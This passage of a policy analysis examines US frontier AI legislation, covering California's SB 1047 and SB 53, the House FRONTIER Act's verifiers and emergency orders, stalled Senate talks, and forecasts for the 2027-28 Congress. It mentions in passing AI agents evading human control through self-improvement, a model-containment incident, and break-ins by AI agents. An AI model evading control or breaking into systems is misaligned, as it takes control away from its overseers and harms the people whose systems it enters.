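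Pairs of similar bills are more informative, such as SB 1047 and SB 53, SB 243 and AB 1064, or the two European directives. In each pair, the same governor or institution accepted one proposal and rejected or dropped the other. Even these comparisons are limited, since SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in its duties, penalties and supporters all at once. The features these laws share may also result from support rather than cause it. A sponsor who lacks votes will often narrow a bill to win them, so a law's narrowness may reflect the concessions its opponents could extract.

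## What the record predicts for frontier AI safety legislation

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed SB 53, which placed much lighter duties on developers. The federal bills on frontier AI mix light duties with heavy ones, so a forecast has to consider their provisions separately.

### Five kinds of provision

| Provision | What it does | Record in earlier state bills |
|---|---|---|
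| Transparency and incident reports | Makes developers publish safety plans and report serious failures | Became law in California and New York |
| Audits | Makes an outside body check the developer | Sponsors dropped them from SB 53 and SB 243; SB 1047 had them |
| Power to block or correct models | Stops a dangerous model, or forces changes to it | New York dropped its ban on deploying models with unreasonable risks |
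| Duty of care | Requires reasonable steps to prevent severe harm | SB 1047 had one, and Newsom vetoed it |
| Private right of action | Lets injured people sue over a breach | Passed for companion chatbots in SB 243; neither state's frontier law has one, except for whistleblowers in California |

This suggests that Congress is more likely to require disclosure than to let injured people sue. But the evidence comes from a few bills in two states, and SB 1047 contained four of the five provisions, so we can't tell from its veto which one mattered most.

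The last two provisions also overlap, because a federal duty of care might help a claimant prove negligence in state court even if only officials could enforce the statute.

### The House bills

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a broad AI framework, and released it on 4 June 2026 with two more members from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and could owe up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also covers subjects including AI literacy and international standards.

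The draft would, for three years, preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one. Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. LawAI, a legal research group, considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

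Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill that covers only frontier models. It has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one before.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
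| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. Suppose a model brings $2 billion a year in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $500 million a year, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model fails. Since nobody has good data on such probabilities, much would depend on the verifier's judgement.

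The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) penalizes the largest developers mainly for procedural failures, such as not hiring a verifier or withholding records from it, so its test is not quite a duty of care. A poor assessment carries no automatic fine, although the Commerce Department could write rules on corrective action.

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

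The section-by-section summary mentions no private right of action. The US Attorney General and any state attorney general who opted in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But a federal suit would bar states from suing over the same violations while it lasted, and would pause any state case already under way.

The bill does contain a liability shield, but it protects verifiers rather than developers. No one could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The claimant would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules would automatically be protected. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other products in public health emergencies.

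Suppose a verifier carelessly approves a model that then shuts down a hospital chain's computers, costing the chain $2 billion. The hospitals could still sue the developer under state law, but not the verifier. Few firms might agree to verify models without this immunity, since one verdict could bankrupt them, but it also means that a careless verifier mainly risks losing its licence. California's SB 813 would have gone further and given certified developers a defence too.

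The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's. States could not impose new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, but generally applicable laws and laws protecting minors would survive. A state law like Rhode Island's strict liability bill seems to fall outside the clause, because it would change who pays for harm rather than what developers must disclose. However, the summary gives no expiry date, while preemption in the June draft would have ended after three years.

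In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, was pressing for a September markup. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he also wanted new rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed no action after 23 July, when the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

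### The Senate talks

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a separate Senate bill, whose text is not public. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on four sources, two of them Senate aides. According to that report, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

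The draft therefore paired the heaviest duty in any of these proposals with the preemption that industry wants. It is unclear from the reports whether injured people could sue over a breach. If the final text did not mention private lawsuits, federal courts would probably not allow them, because they seldom infer a right to sue that a statute doesn't create.

By the end of September the talks had stopped. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz as saying that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He had cancelled a markup before the August recess to focus on child safety. Cruz said he was willing to act on the bill and blamed the delay on a lack of agreement between the parties. His explanation fits the view that the bill lacked votes, although a chair who decides not to hold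 a markup has an obvious reason to blame disagreement between the parties.

All three negotiators are about to lose their positions. Thune will no longer lead a majority, Cruz will no longer chair a committee, and Klobuchar is leaving the Senate after being elected governor of Minnesota (Breslin 2026, *What happens to Amy Klobuchar's US Senate seat*). Any new talks will need at least one new Democrat.

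### The new majority and its chairs

Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to issue subpoenas. In a letter of 19 November, Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026) said the party could hold "as many as 56 seats" in the Senate, up from 47 now. The next table assumes that Democrats choose committee chairs by seniority, as they usually do.

| Committee | Chair in 2026 | Democrat in line |
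|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Ted Cruz | Maria Cantwell |
| Senate Judiciary | Chuck Grassley | Unsettled, because Dick Durbin is leaving |
| House Energy and Commerce | Brett Guthrie | Frank Pallone |
| House Science | Brian Babin | Zoe Lofgren |

Cantwell published a framework on catastrophic AI risk in October, so the Senate committee most likely to handle frontier safety should have a chair who wants to legislate. Judiciary, which has the AI LEAD Act, is harder to predict. Josh Hawley loses the chairmanship of the subcommittee where he held hearings on AI liability. Pallone has been cautious about the SELF DRIVE Act, and his views on preemption will matter for the FRONTIER Act too.

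The committees will also have investigations to run. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a running list of the inquiries that lawmakers have promised, on subjects including data centres, surveillance and the chipmaker Nvidia. Investigations can build a case for a law, but they take time that members could spend on markups and may harden Republican opposition.

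AI liability also came up when Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats. Van Hollen wanted to hold AI companies liable for harm caused by their products and to change the procedures that let bills languish, according to *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026). *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reported that he also proposed mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies and a ban on AI systems improving themselves (recursive self-improvement) where this could let AI agents evade human control. Schumer's spokesperson answered that Schumer had spent months preparing comprehensive AI legislation with the incoming chairs.

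Schumer won the secret ballot on 1 December (MPR News, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Twelve senators voted for Van Hollen (Lee, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*, 2026). Many of them had reasons unrelated to AI, such as wanting a new face, so the result is weak evidence about support for developer liability. But it makes a change in procedure less likely, and the chairs and the leader will keep their power to hold bills back.

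### The dispute over a select committee

Because AI bills fall to several committees, some senators want a new committee for them. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called in September for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In his letter, Hickenlooper asked both candidates for leader to consider a select committee that would "complement" the existing committees, while Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both houses.

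The main question about a select committee on AI is whether it could send bills to the floor. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a House select committee on global warming. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, objected, and the new committee could hold hearings but not send bills to the floor. The climate bill that the House later passed came out of Energy and Commerce. A similar committee on AI would draw attention to the issue, but the existing chairs could still block bills.

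From 1946 to 1977, Congress concentrated jurisdiction over nearly all nuclear legislation in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could report bills to both houses. This arrangement produced a liability law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, but the law capped what the nuclear industry would pay for an accident, and critics thought the committee had grown too close to the industry. The present proposals fall well short of that model, and Cantwell and Pallone would have strong reason to resist it.

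### What each explanation predicts for 2027 and 2028

If Republican chairs and leaders were holding back bills that most members wanted, some of those bills should now move quickly. The DEFIANCE Act should get a House vote, and a successor to the AI LEAD Act should get a markup. Cox and McCubbins' version of the theory, in which leaders protect their party's majority, also predicts that leaders of a party that wants more liability will start blocking bills like the RISE Act and any preemption bill with weak federal rules. If disputes over jurisdiction were the obstacle, little should change.

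If bills stall because too few legislators want the change, they should leave committee and then stop. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they need four Republicans to end a filibuster, instead of the 13 they need now, and 11 to override a veto, instead of 20. But some of the new Democrats would come from Republican states such as Kansas and may not vote with their party on lawsuits.

Climate policy shows how each explanation can be right about a different stage. In November 2008 House Democrats replaced Dingell as chair with Henry Waxman of California, who wanted stronger climate rules. His committee approved a cap on greenhouse gas emissions in May 2009, and the House passed the bill 219 to 212 in June. The Senate never voted on it, although Democrats held the White House and close to 60 Senate seats.

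Organised interests will probably matter less for transparency rules than for rules about lawsuits. Some AI companies accept disclosure, but business groups will still oppose a private right of action and trial lawyers will still oppose a liability shield. The FRONTIER Act's protection for verifiers could lead trial lawyers to oppose a bill they might otherwise have ignored. Lorenz found that varied coalitions help bills more when the parties share power, which favours the FRONTIER Act if its supporters are as varied as its sponsors claim. Rep. Trahan's office published a collection of endorsements, *What They're Saying*, within a week of the bill's introduction, but a sponsor's list leaves out opponents.

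If sponsors are mainly taking positions, the new Congress will produce more bills and staged votes but few laws. Democrats could pass a strict bill in the House and campaign against the Republicans who stop it. Hickenlooper's letter partly fits this pattern. He described the two years before the presidential election as an "audition" and thought a select committee could help position Democrats as the party Americans trust. But he also wanted the party to deliver results, and a party that controls both chambers has a harder time blaming others when it passes nothing.

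### Why preemption and safety rules come together

All three proposals combine federal duties with limits on state law. To see why, suppose a provision is worth the following to Democrats and to the Republicans whose votes they need, and each group blocks any package that leaves it worse off.

| Package | Democrats | Republicans needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal safety rules | +3 | −1 | Blocked |
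| Preemption | −2 | +3 | Blocked |
| Both together | +1 | +2 | Passes |
| Both, plus a private right of action | +2 | −1 | Blocked |

The private right of action adds 1 to the package's value for Democrats and subtracts 3 for Republicans, which is enough to prevent a deal. Preemption can also prevent one. If safety groups persuade Democrats to count the loss of state laws as −4 rather than −2, the combined package's value to Democrats falls to −1. These numbers are invented, but the campaign against Trahan's June draft tried to make Democrats see the loss of state laws as worse.

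President Trump's position makes the same trade more plausible. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that the White House wants Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" and thinks states should not regulate AI development, but would let them keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. Trump might therefore sign a bill that imposed modest federal duties if it also preempted state laws, and would be much more likely to veto safety rules that left all state laws in place.

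### Farhang's finding on distrust of the president

Sean Farhang, the political scientist who joined Burbank in studying bills to restrict lawsuits, offers a reason to expect more support for private suits. Congress can rely on an agency, private lawsuits, or both to enforce the rules it sets for an industry. The president influences the agency but has little control over who sues. In *The Litigation State* (2010), Farhang examined federal laws from the second half of the twentieth century and found that Congress gave private plaintiffs stronger incentives, such as recovery of their lawyers' fees, when its majority disagreed more with the president.

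The Civil Rights Act of 1991 is a good example for the coming Congress because it widened the right to sue under a president who had opposed an earlier version, but only after Congress limited the damages. Democrats controlled both houses when President George H. W. Bush vetoed the first version in 1990. The Senate's 66 to 34 vote to override him fell one short. The next year Bush signed a compromise that let victims of intentional job discrimination seek damages, capped at $50,000 to $300,000 depending on the employer's size.

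Farhang's condition clearly holds now. The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official write the rules and license the verifiers, and would let the Commerce Secretary, currently Howard Lutnick, suspend models. On 23 November Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised to investigate what he called "corrupt abuse of power by Howard Lutnick and the Department of Commerce" in a dispute over Nvidia. Democrats are unlikely to trust Lutnick with emergency orders against AI companies. They may also notice that the US Attorney General could freeze a state's case by filing a federal one.

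That distrust should push Democrats to seek stronger powers for state attorneys general, an enforcer outside the Commerce Department, or private suits. Trahan has kept her CLAIM Act, which covers suits by third parties, separate from the FRONTIER Act. This may help the FRONTIER Act, the safety bill, keep its Republican support.

Private lawsuits also fit frontier risks less well than job discrimination. Thousands of workers experience discrimination every year and can sue over it. A catastrophe that kills more than 50 people would produce claimants only afterwards, and the company might not be able to pay them. Someone who merely relied on a misleading safety report would probably struggle to sue in federal court, where plaintiffs have to show concrete harm. The prediction from Farhang's work is therefore strongest for frequent harms, such as break-ins by AI agents.

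### How frontier AI differs from the earlier cases

The stalled liability bills rarely had as much public attention as frontier AI has now. But attention was already high in September, when House leaders would not schedule an AI safety vote and the Senate talks broke down.

A disaster could do more than attention to get a frontier AI liability law passed. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s, and a dispute over preempting state law caused much of the delay. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. In August 1990 the House approved the final Oil Pollution Act by 360 votes to 0, and President Bush signed it. The Act made spillers strictly liable up to a cap, created a fund for further losses and left state laws in place. It is the best precedent for a Democratic Congress passing a federal liability law under a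 Republican president, and it took a disaster to end the deadlock. The AI incidents of summer 2026 led to hearings and new drafts, but did not have a comparable effect.

Companies also accept some of these rules. Anthropic backed SB 53, and a developer that already publishes a safety plan loses little if its rivals have to publish one too. Such support helps disclosure bills pass but does almost nothing for liability bills.

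The executive branch, meanwhile, has begun to control models without a new law. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the result as licensing in practice. Some legislators may decide that they no longer need a statute, but LawAI argued that the episode showed the need for a lawful and transparent process.

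The FRONTIER Act would turn that argument into a dispute over power. According to Trahan's summary, the bill's emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would get deadlines and a court hearing, and the administration would lose some of the freedom it used in June. That gives Trump a reason to oppose the bill even with preemption in it.

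State law has also changed. When the AV START Act failed, a company that disliked the bill could accept existing law. Frontier developers now face California's law, New York's from 1 January, and another in Illinois. As more such laws pass, developers gain more from a single federal rule, and Democrats give up more by agreeing to one. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

### Predictions that events can check

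The forecasts start from the rates for 2023 and 2024, when committees reported 8.5 per cent of bills and there were 274 laws to 1,378 reported bills, a ratio of about 20 per cent. If members introduce five substantively different bills requiring transparency or incident reports from frontier developers, the chance that committees report at least one is 36 per cent (1 minus 0.915 to the fifth power). Multiplying by 20 per cent gives a 7 per cent chance of a law.

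Those figures treat frontier bills as average, but the new majority has promised to give them priority. The forecast allows for this by raising the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For the committee stage, it multiplies the odds by four, from 0.56 to 2.24, raising the chance from 36 to 69 per cent. For the stages after committee, it multiplies them by three because of the possible trade over preemption, raising the chance from 20 to 43 per cent. Together, these give a chance of about 30 per cent. Both multipliers are judgements, and a reader who rejects them can use the middle column. Each forecast runs to 3 January 2029, when the next Congress ends.

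| Prediction | Base rate alone | After the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| A committee in either chamber reports a bill requiring transparency or incident reports from frontier developers | 36% | 69% |
| Such a requirement becomes federal law | 7% | 30% |
| A federal law gives injured people a new right to sue frontier developers | 1% | 5% |
| The House passes the DEFIANCE Act or a close successor | 29% | 62% |
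| Senate Judiciary reports a successor to the AI LEAD Act | 8.5% | 27% |

The third row assumes that one in six federal frontier laws would include a private right of action. One of the four state AI laws in the earlier comparison gave injured people a new right to sue, but neither frontier law did. A federal bill also has to get past a filibuster and a Republican president. The DEFIANCE figure starts from the 274 laws per 935 bills that passed a chamber, a rough guide to how often the other chamber agrees. The last two rows both use a multiplier of four. With a multiplier of two, the DEFIANCE forecast would be 45 per cent.

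Only 34 of the last Congress's 274 laws came in its first year, so the chance of a federal transparency requirement by 31 December 2027, the end of the next Congress's first year, is about 4 per cent. If there is none by then, that would be only weak evidence about the final outcome. The committee forecasts can be proved wrong sooner, since new chairs who want a bill have no reason to wait for the second year.

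If neither the DEFIANCE Act nor any frontier bill reaches the House floor by the end of 2027, Republican gatekeeping would look like a poor explanation for why these bills stall, unless the new leaders dislike the bills themselves.

The theory of pivotal legislators would be hard to defend if the Senate ended debate on a strong liability bill with votes to spare, or if Trump signed one without getting preemption or a cap on damages in return. The clearest evidence for the theory would be a failed vote to end debate with 50 to 59 senators in favour. If the Senate leader never schedules the vote, it will again be hard to tell whether gatekeeping or a lack of votes stopped the bill.

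Lobbying by organised interests will look important if sponsors add a private right of action to a bill that companies have endorsed, and the endorsements and Republican cosponsors both disappear within weeks. It will look much less important if the cosponsors stay. If position-taking is the explanation, House votes should cluster in the months before the November 2028 election, on bills that nobody has tried to negotiate with the Senate. Serious talks in early 2027, with a revised text that makes concessions on preemption or enforcement, would count against that explanation.
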